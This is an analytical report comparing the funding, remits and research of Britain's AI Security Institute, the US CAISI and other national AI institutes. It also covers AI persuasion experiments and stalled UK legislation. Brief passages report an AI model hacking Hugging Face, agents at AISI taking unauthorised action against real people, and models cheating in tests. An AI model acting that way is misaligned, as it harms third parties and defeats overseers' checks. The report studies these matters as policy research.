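NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI a mission that resembles Kyle's list in Munich. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and looks for back doors and malign influence in foreign systems. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Kyle gave AISI no such duty, and American officials could invoke CAISI's against a strict British law on frontier models.

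The word "demonstrable" makes it easy to leave out harms that build up slowly across society, but NIST did not drop them altogether. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that a consortium of about 280 outside organisations had also lost "safety" from its name, but kept a task group on risks and impacts and another on "bias and limitations of generative tools". Formally, this is more than Kyle left to AISI, but it may amount to very little in practice, since NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements. It is also unclear from the second group's title whether "bias" means discrimination or a political slant.

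### What the new name did for CAISI's money

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that CAISI had received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Over that period, the presidency passed from Biden to Trump and the centre dropped "safety" from its name. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which is consistent with AISI receiving £60 million a year at about $1.33 to the pound.

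The ratio exaggerates the gap a little. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal modernisation fund, and NIST had about $45 million for its other work on AI. CAISI was still much smaller than AISI. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year to do a minimal job and $84 million, close to what AISI already had, to do everything the government had asked of it.

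Both bodies had adopted the language of national security and economic strength, but one had several times the money of the other, so that language cannot by itself explain AISI's budget. The amount each government started with is a better predictor. Sunak's government began with £100 million, and the Americans with $10 million.

Trump's officials eventually asked Congress, in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, put the new budget at $28 million. The slides show NIST's total budget falling by 28 per cent, excluding one-off projects that members of Congress had added. AI was the only programme due to grow. Quantum science and biotechnology, which the administration also calls priorities, would each lose about a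 third.

The submission justified the increase by citing American "dominance over foreign competitors", tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and the need to analyse Chinese models. It set aside $5 million for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Of the budgets compared, this one gives the clearest sign that arguments from security and growth can protect a testing body's funding while neighbouring bodies lose money. The increase is still only a request. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by 20 November, when the law firm Steptoe reported in *The Topline* (2026) that negotiations were deadlocked ahead of an 11 December deadline.

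Congress was also considering a bill to establish CAISI by statute, with $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof of urgency. The summer's break-ins strengthened the case for funding, as they did in Britain.

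### Access and its price

CAISI gained access to models despite its small budget. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The centre also works with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. CAISI had the advantage of being part of the developers' own government. The comparison supports the view that access depends more on the home government's power than on a testing body's size or label.

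That closeness brought political trouble. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to help run the centre, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. One was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office later asked developers to keep new models from AISI. By October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior staff into its own offices. That month the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This was presumably because Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported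 in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

Burnham had moved AISI towards the centre of government in July, and the American centre was moving in the same direction. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the American centre prominence and perhaps money. Others feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy body, argued that the administration was framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His complaint resembles Wæver's prediction about the effects of labelling something a security issue.

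The Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had asked why its safety reports no longer appeared. This slightly overstates the change, because NIST has listed guidance from the renamed centre on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, and in late November its home page still displayed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If reports on American models have stopped appearing while one on a Chinese model stays on display, the public is learning mostly about foreign dangers. AISI went on publishing results for American models into December under a similar label, so the security framing creates a risk of secrecy but does not always lead to it.

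### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a useful British comparison because Peter Kyle was responsible for both it and the AI Security Institute. The government founded the Turing in 2015 as a charity and joint venture with universities, and it relies heavily on public money. In 2023 it adopted a strategy focused on health, the environment and national security. The 2024 Budget gave it £100 million over five years for work on all three.

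In July 2025, five months after he renamed AISI, Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, demanding a focus on defence and national security and a change of leadership. He repeated the demand in August and warned that the government could review the Turing's long-term funding in 2026. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September. Her permanent successor, George Williamson, came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for the intelligence services, and was due to start in May 2026.

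Kyle's letters did not cause all the cuts. The Turing had begun consulting on redundancies in October 2024, putting about 140 of its 440 staff at risk, and 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in its leaders that December. About 50 staff were at risk in a further restructuring when Kyle intervened. The Turing's own difficulties therefore contributed at least as much to the job losses as the turn towards defence did. The loss of priority for health and the environment is clearer, because the 2023 strategy had placed them alongside national security and Kyle wanted defence to come first.

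The Turing's treatment does not show that ministers were rewarding security work generally. Kyle certainly preferred such work, and he made much the same demand of two institutes within five months, which suggests that the preference was his own and not a disguise that AISI's staff had devised. That fits the alignment reading better than the protection reading. But he offered the Turing no new money for complying, and he threatened its existing funding even though its strategy had included national security for two years. In April 2026, with the change of direction well under way, news emerged that a UKRI review had found the Turing weak on strategy and value for money. The reviewer wanted it to be "focused, effective and aligned to national need".

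The two British institutes differ more in reputation than in subject matter. Ministers could point to results from AISI that nobody else in Britain produced, whereas the Turing's own staff were telling newspapers that it was badly run. Carpenter's theory suggests that Kyle would leave AISI alone and interfere with the Turing. He interfered with both, but he threatened only the Turing's funding.

The Turing, Britain's other national AI institute, is a charity, so Kyle could not change it with a press release, as he had changed AISI. He had to put his demands to its chair, and the dispute became public. He still largely got his way because he could threaten its funding. If AISI had been put at arm's length from government, as Kyle once promised, it might have resisted him more openly without being much safer. His pressure also made the Turing less likely to take up the research on discrimination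 that AISI was no longer to focus on.

### Institutes that kept the word

Several governments went on using "safety". Canada's institute opened in November 2024 inside the federal industry department, with CA$50 million over five years. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, nine months after Kyle had dropped the word, and still called it a safety institute. It has A$29.9 million over four years. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force, so an institute can use the word "safety" and still have links with defence. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, employs about 23 people.

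At late-2025 exchange rates, the Canadian and Australian budgets come to between £3 million and £6 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's £60 million. CAISI's $10 million is about £7.5 million, much closer to those budgets than to AISI's. The institutes' names don't match the difference in funding. AISI is the only well-funded one, and it already was when it had "safety" in its name.

None of the three shared AISI's early access to Claude Mythos in April 2026. Differences in size and experience are enough to explain that, so the comparison cannot show whether the word "safety" counted against them. All three belong to an international network of such institutes, which governments agreed to set up in May 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator.

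The names of these institutes partly follow diplomatic fashion, and a name chosen for that reason reveals little about what the staff do. Singapore's institute began in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre and became an AI Safety Institute in May 2024, the month governments agreed to form the network. France founded its institute two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich and put the word *sécurité* in its title, but the French word covers both safety and security.

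| Body | Pressure faced | Framing adopted | Money | Access to models | Remit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | New government at home; hostility to "safety" in Washington | Security and growth | £60 million a year from 2026–27, with £120 million more promised | Early access, partly lost and regained in 2026 | Focus on bias and freedom of speech |
| CAISI | Planned dismissals; Trump rescinds Biden's order | Growth in the name, security in the mission | $10 million a year, unchanged; a large increase requested | Agreements with five developers; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Emphasis narrowed to "demonstrable risks" |
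| Alan Turing Institute | Kyle demands new leaders and threatens a funding review | Defence and national security | £100 million over five years from 2024 | Does not depend on it | Equal priority for health and the environment |
| Canada | None known | Safety | CA$50 million over five years | No Claude Mythos in April 2026 | None known |
| Australia | None known | Safety | A$29.9 million over four years | No Claude Mythos in April 2026 | None known |
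| Japan | None known | Safety | Budget unclear; about 23 staff | No Claude Mythos in April 2026 | None known |

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The three institutes that kept "safety" in their names are weak evidence that the word is harmless, because keeping a name proves little unless someone has tried to change it. CAISI and the Turing faced such pressure, and both gave way. The table therefore lacks the most useful comparison, a body that refused to change when politicians threatened it. Such a body might have lost its funding, or ministers might have lost interest and left it alone.

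The cases are also few, and they differ in more than framing. A British chancellor whose party controls the Commons can usually deliver the budget he announces, but an American president has to persuade Congress, so CAISI's flat funding may reflect deadlock there as much as any judgement of its worth. The institutes' starting sizes also differed by a factor of ten or more, and a small institute may stay small because it never had the staff to produce results that would impress a finance ministry.

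The cases are also not independent. Kyle made the decisions about both British bodies, Trump's return affected AISI as well as CAISI, and the institutes copy one another's names and methods through their network.

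## What the Institute studied after its remit changed

Critics predicted in February 2025 that some subjects would disappear from AISI's work under its new security framing. If the framing did narrow the work, the effect should show in what staff published afterwards. Evidence for testing the prediction includes the Institute's research agenda, grants and blog, as well as its large experiments on how chatbots influence people, some of which its staff began well after the Munich speech.

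### What critics expected to lose

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the Institute's scope. He feared that "a whole range of harms to people and society" would go unaddressed, and could not tell whether anyone else in government planned to deal with them. He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. His warning is relevant to the government's growth aims, because if AI adoption depends on public trust, discrimination would hold back growth.

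Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, was more worried about the data used to train AI models. He told The Independent that if the government ignored this issue, the most powerful internet platforms would decide the matter themselves. Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that people commenting on the Institute's LinkedIn page objected more broadly that AI safety also covers transparency, data security and responsible use.

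Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was concerned about AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks could clear such systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. AI Now did not mention bias. Her warning about superficial checks can't be tested from AISI's publications, since checks on military systems would be secret. Contrary to her advice on industry partnerships, AISI has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

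### The agenda and the grants

Less than three months after the Munich speech, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, scientific capabilities that could help someone make a weapon, other criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". The founding document of 2023 had grouped the first three under misuse. Loss of control had become "autonomous systems", and work on safeguards continued in a separate group of teams that study solutions. The single 2023 heading for effects on society had become two, which gave the subject more prominence on paper.

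The Human Influence team ran studies in which people talked to AI systems, to learn how easily a system could persuade or deceive them, whether they formed one-sided emotional bonds with it, and whether it could steer them without their noticing, "for commercial or political ends". The Societal Resilience team, which the agenda called a new activity for 2025, would track how businesses and the public were using AI. Its list of dangers included excessive reliance on AI, financial markets disrupted by interacting AI agents, and changes in the labour market. When the Institute introduced the team, it mentioned chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, and schools struggling with tools that undermined learning.

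Neither team's plans mention bias or discrimination. This is odd, because the Societal Resilience team said it would concentrate on AI that people meet in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to". That description fits software that screens job applicants or benefit claimants, and discrimination is one of the best-known faults of such software. The most likely explanation is that ministers had ruled the subject out in February, though the agenda gives no reason.

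The agenda is inconsistent about which risks qualify for study. One passage gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security, but a few paragraphs later the risks must do both. Emotional dependence on chatbots might pass the first test but would probably fail the second. Staff seem to have applied the looser test.

The grants show a clearer shift. In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute invited researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each for work on "systemic" AI safety, its term for dangers that arise as society comes to depend on AI. It kept the programme after its change of name and announced 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total if none exceeded the limit. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had 60 grants and £27 million, including contributions from outside partners. AISI still funded research on society, but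 much more money was going to research on controlling AI.

### Counting what it published

The AI Security Institute listed 97 posts on its blog between 5 February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after. The table groups them by subject, based on their titles and one-line summaries. Each post counts once, under the danger it mainly concerns, and posts about defences against a particular danger count under that danger. "Loss of control" includes models that act against the wishes of their users or overseers, ways of containing them, and alignment research. Fraud and child sexual abuse have their own row because they fit no other heading. The last row holds software tools, methods, partnerships, news of the Institute, and tests covering several dangers.

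| Main subject | Before the renaming (12 months) | After it (about 20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 6 |
| Other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 8 |
| No single danger | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Loss of control is the largest subject by a wide margin, although DSIT's February press release left it out. It accounts for 18 of the 46 later posts that concern a particular danger. The 18 include two posts about an incident at AISI itself in 2026, when agents it was testing took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Some classifications are debatable, such as counting models that cheat in tests under loss of control, but moving the doubtful cases would not change the order of the largest subjects.

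Eight of the 46 posts, or 17 per cent, concern societal harms. They cover persuasion, voters' use of chatbots, flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI, how people use AI agents, productivity at work, the Societal Resilience team's plans and the systemic safety grants. AISI files its study of AI-assisted fraud under societal resilience, and counting all three crime posts as societal would raise the share to 24 per cent. Only two societal posts predate the change, which is too few to tell whether the share rose or fell.

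No post's title or summary in either period mentions bias, discrimination or freedom of speech. Bias was in the remit throughout the first period, but the AI Safety Institute did not give it a post of its own in that year. This supports Kyle's claim that the work "doesn't centre on" judging bias. But a summary leaves out most of a post, so the Institute may still have done some work on bias. For example, its February 2024 account of its approach to evaluations also described some recent demonstrations, which could have included tests for bias.

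A count of posts also gives a post about a software tool the same weight as an experiment with tens of thousands of participants. It understates chemical and biological work, which AISI declined to describe in its agenda and has good reason to keep secret. The Institute lists its research papers separately, and some never get a post, including one of its most striking societal studies, a comparison of AI with expert human persuaders.

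### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

The first of the two large persuasion studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. The researchers, several of them AISI staff, had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talk to an AI model, and rate the statements again. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and told the models which way to shift participants' views. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

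A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. When told to supply facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, never added more than a point.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift someone's belief most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A campaign with little money could therefore run a similarly persuasive chatbot. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, according to checks on 466,769 of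 their claims.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, simplified one finding from this work. It states that persuasiveness increases with model size among both open-source and commercial models, but the paper found a reliable increase only among the open-source models that the researchers had tuned themselves. Among commercial models, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the true effect could be positive or negative. The difference matters for policy because it suggests that how a company trains its model affects persuasion more than the model's size does.

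Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, the researchers compared the change in participants' opinions with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

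| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved | Extra change achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have said in their place. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It won mainly by making more checkable claims, and people largely could not tell accurate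 claims from inaccurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a measurable effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that much attention.

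The dates of these experiments help show whether societal work continued. A paper from 2025 may rest on research that began before the renaming, but the third experiment of the first study used a version of GPT-4o released at the end of March 2025, after the name had changed. The opinion experiments in the second study took place between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Chris Summerfield, whom the AI Safety Institute had hired in 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts, was a senior researcher on the second study, so he was doing similar work under the new name.

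The researchers also looked beyond foreign propaganda and fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. AISI depends on the same companies for access to models, so the warning is evidence against the idea that this dependence keeps its researchers quiet about corporate power.

### Voters and lonely users

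AISI's research on elections was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election, 32 per cent of chatbot users had used AI to look into election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to about 13 per cent of eligible voters. In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up believing as much accurate information, and as little misinformation, as people who searched the internet themselves. AISI added that other studies had found otherwise and that the question remained open.

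AISI published the findings of its election survey in September 2025, though the survey may have begun before the remit changed that February. The American government suspects foreign officials of censorship when they deal with misinformation, so an institute anxious to please Washington could have shelved the results. If the remit changed to align the institute with Washington, research on misinformation should have stopped soon afterwards. The publication therefore counts against that reading, but the finding was unlikely to offend the White House, since it cleared chatbots of contributing to misinformation.

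The same report covered emotional dependence, the subject furthest from the language of defence. In a survey of 2,028 people, designed to match the British census, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which is slightly too high. More importantly, the yearly figure includes people who tried it once, so the weekly and daily figures are better measures of possible dependence.

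Staff also studied how people react when a companion chatbot stops working, using an online forum for users of CharacterAI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Forum users normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, the rate rose to more than 30 times the average. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep in terms that resembled drug withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably among the keenest users, so the study shows that strong dependence exists but not how common it is.

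These findings answer part of Birtwistle's criticism, because AISI kept studying harm to individuals. But describing a harm is not the same as testing models for it. In its agenda, AISI promised to assess whether asking chatbots for advice on health or relationships harms people's wellbeing, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions randomised trials on emotional dependence without giving their results. AISI's cyber testers can tell a developer before release that a model is dangerous. Nothing AISI has published shows it giving developers a similar warning that a model is likely to make lonely people dependent. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) still counted effects on mental health among the harms AI had already caused, and described lawmakers as caught between those harms and fears of a future catastrophe.

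### Where work on bias went

Kyle had assigned bias to two DSIT programmes, which lost their parent department in July 2026. Regulators have a stronger claim to deal with bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, which forbids employers and service providers to discriminate. Britain's data protection regulator can act when an organisation uses personal data unfairly, and unlike AISI it has legal power to demand information. Both can act against an employer whose recruitment software marks down women. But they mostly deal with the organisation that uses a system, often after a complaint, whereas a fault in a general-purpose model may affect thousands of organisations at once. Neither regulator is known to receive unreleased models from developers.

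Researchers outside government have taken on part of the work. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme based in universities, has examined whether AI will widen the gender pay gap. It found no significant difference in exposure to AI between occupations where women earn more and those where men do, but warned that gaps in the British data made its results less reliable. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that two-thirds of respondents trusted AI models for health information. Surveys like these don't need developers' help, so university researchers can do them just as well as AISI.

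In June 2026, ministers created the AI Economics Institute, a joint unit of HM Treasury and DSIT, as a separate body to study AI's effects on jobs, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). It took over DSIT's Future of Work Unit, with which AISI had run a pilot study in February 2026 on how much AI speeds up common office tasks. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI) prospectus* sets out questions about how AI's effects on workers vary by income, region and demographic group, and how the gains are split between workers and owners of capital.

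These are important questions about inequality, and the new body's position in the Treasury should help it get attention. It will study economic outcomes, so its economists may find out if young women lose more jobs than young men. But they are unlikely to discover that a new model gives worse career advice to users with Muslim names, because that requires testing the model itself. None of the bodies that now cover bias is known to have model access comparable to AISI's.

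### Is specialisation a good enough reason?

There is a reasonable case for AISI leaving bias to others. AISI is small, and few people in Britain know how to test whether a model could attack a power grid, while many more know how to test for discrimination. Two regulators also have a legal duty to address discrimination.

Special access to models also matters less for studying bias than for cyber testing. A researcher who wants to know whether a model favours some job applicants can buy an ordinary subscription and send the model the same application a thousand times under different names. Testing the version on sale is arguably better, since employers use that version. The results arrive after release, but the developer can still correct the fault.

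But the same reasoning would have kept AISI out of political persuasion, which university researchers can also study using commercially available models. Both persuasion studies have several university-based authors. Though AISI is small, it and its partners were able to recruit nearly 77,000 people for the first study alone. Testing for bias would cost far less, because it needs no human participants, only software of the kind AISI already has. A shortage of staff could explain why bias was a low priority, but not the public promise to leave it out.

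The regulators' legal duties don't settle whether AISI should study discrimination either. AISI studies fraud even though the police and the Home Office have a much larger role in it, because a technical body can tell them what the newest models make possible. It could do the same for the equality regulator. Testing for discrimination in hiring would not require judging which opinions people may express, so worries about censorship were no reason to rule it out.

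### Harms without an enemy

Wæver's argument about the security label suggests that harms caused by an enemy would stay in the remit and unintended harms would fade from it. The 2023 founding document listed six kinds of harm to society, which allows a fairly direct test of this prediction.

| Harm listed in 2023 | What AISI published after February 2025 | Does it need an enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Survey of emotional use; study of a chatbot's breakdowns | No |
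| Manipulation | Persuasion experiments; studies of flattery and of AI systems that hide what they are | No, though an enemy could exploit it |
| Damage to democracy | Study of voters' use of chatbots | No, though an enemy could exploit it |
| Loss of privacy | A joint exercise with other countries that included leaks of sensitive information by AI agents | Not always |
| Biased outputs | No post on the subject | No |
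| Systemic discrimination | No post on the subject | No |

AISI kept studying some societal subjects even where staff could not describe them as threats. It studied psychological harm at some length, although nobody intends such harm, and its research on flattery and office work did not involve an enemy either. Some subjects did benefit from being described as threats. A persuasive chatbot looks more like a security problem when a hostile state might use it, and in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues mentioned that possibility alongside the risk that powerful companies would gain influence.

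AISI gives a different rule for choosing its subjects in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It looks for effects on society that are "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves aside more diffuse economic or environmental ones. This rule explains its interest in persuasion, which better-trained models do better, and perhaps in emotional attachment. It also gives a reason to leave employment to economists. It is a less convincing reason to ignore bias, which testers can measure in particular models and compare from one version to the next. Of the harms listed in 2023, the two that disappeared from AISI's published plans were the two that a minister had told it not to focus on.

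Other pressures may outweigh the minister's instruction. AISI's last blog post on a societal harm dates from 8 June 2026, and the next 18 deal with cyber-attacks, biological tools, agents that break their rules, and the security of AISI's own tests. The gap is only four and a half months long, and researchers were still following up the persuasion experiments in September. But if it lasts, the agents' behaviour that summer will have displaced societal research, a year and a half after the change of name that critics expected to end it.

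## What happened to the case for binding rules

The misbehaviour of AI agents in the summer of 2026 also revived interest in a promised law that ministers had almost stopped mentioning. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but by early December 2026 the party had governed for 29 months without publishing a draft. Blaming the delay on the language of security and growth requires evidence that this language came first and that ministers used it as a reason to wait.

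### A delay that began in 2024

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that Labour did not fully commit to a bill in that session. Later that month Kyle promised to open a consultation shortly. Ministers were supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, according to *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), a Computer Weekly article by Lord Holmes, a peer who has proposed his own AI bill. Neither the consultation nor the draft appeared.

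One possible reason, according to Ritchie and colleagues, is that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily invest elsewhere. They quote Kyle as saying in 2024 that some of these companies outspent the entire British state on innovation, so ministers should show a "sense of humility" and deal with them through "statecraft", as they would with other countries. But in opposition, in November 2023, he had criticised Sunak for refusing to hurry after warning the public of "national security risks which could end our way of life".

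All this happened before the Institute was renamed in February 2025, so the new name can't have caused the early delay. The growth agenda might have contributed, although in July 2024 Kyle had presented the law itself as good for growth. During the 15 months when the Institute had "safety" in its title, neither the Conservative nor the Labour government introduced a bill on frontier AI.

### From missed dates to no dates

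After the change of name, ministers stopped giving dates for legislation. Clark's answer of July 2025 did not mention the Institute's statutory footing. That November a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In evidence published by UK Parliament, probably given in late 2025, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year. The witness said the government had described the scope of the law as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that this would be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

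In March 2026 Holmes was still waiting for the consultation. A new session of Parliament opened in May without an AI bill, and lawyers writing on Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. If they are right, a government bill announced in that speech would come more than three years after the promise.

So the delay began before the change of name, and ministers let the promise lapse afterwards. In the same period, Trump returned to office in January 2025 and Kendall later replaced Kyle. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that in December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign for binding rules that urged Starmer to resist American pressure. DSIT replied that existing regulators already covered AI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, from the same month, blamed "competing priorities",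 which is vague but may be the most accurate explanation.

Narayan gave the bluntest refusal at the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, when he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He was talking about a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outperform people and escape their control, and not about the manifesto promise. According to Breese, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect banned it already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

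Neither reason is strong. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but does not usually commit a crime. The courts have hardly tested the point. In the closest British case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that it had no evidence the training took place in Britain. Relying on the lack of data centres is even odder for this government, because its growth plan would weaken that safeguard by expanding Britain's computing infrastructure. In January 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords, named that expansion first among the Action Plan's measures, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

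### Did ministers use the new language as a reason to wait?

The growth framing could weaken the case for a law by making any rule that slows a company down look bad for growth. The plainest official statement of that view predates the Institute. In a March 2023 white paper, Sunak's ministers wrote that regulating the large models behind chatbots at that stage would "risk stifling innovation".

Labour ministers have seldom said outright that binding rules would harm growth. In July 2026 a peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister began the reply, in Westminster Brief, with Britain's sovereign capabilities, infrastructure and AI growth zones, but did not argue that standards would harm growth. People who want a law also use the language of growth. Holmes called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" and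 cited a British scheme, since copied by almost a hundred jurisdictions, that lets financial technology firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

A second possible effect is that, if AISI depends on companies' goodwill, ministers might avoid any law that could offend them. Kyle came closest to saying so in Munich, where he said the Institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies". But he was describing how testing worked, and shortly before the speech he was still promising to make the agreements compulsory.

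Outside advisers had already recommended keeping the two roles apart. In September 2024 a Tony Blair Institute report urged the government to make the AI Safety Institute an independent scientific body and resist calls to turn it into a regulator. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the report's contributors included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Companies may well prefer a tester with no power over them, but the report did not oppose all legislation. It opposed a single new AI regulator and called on ministers to fill gaps in the existing rules. Keeping AISI out of enforcement is compatible with a strict law, provided that another body enforces it.

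There is better evidence that having a respected testing body lets ministers claim they are doing enough. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, Narayan said in DSIT's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". DSIT stressed in the same release that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. Asked in January 2026 whether Britain was ready for AI's risks, Leong cited the Action Plan and then AISI. Four days later the government told the Lords that AISI's findings would inform existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief. In May Narayan listed AISI first among three things the government was doing to ensure companies developed AI responsibly.

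In August 2026 Narayan came closer to arguing against legislation. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. As evidence that the arrangements worked, he said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every major Western frontier model. Within weeks Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 and AISI had lost early access to other new American models. Ministers responded by lobbying Washington, and the condition Narayan had set for a law dropped out of the discussion.

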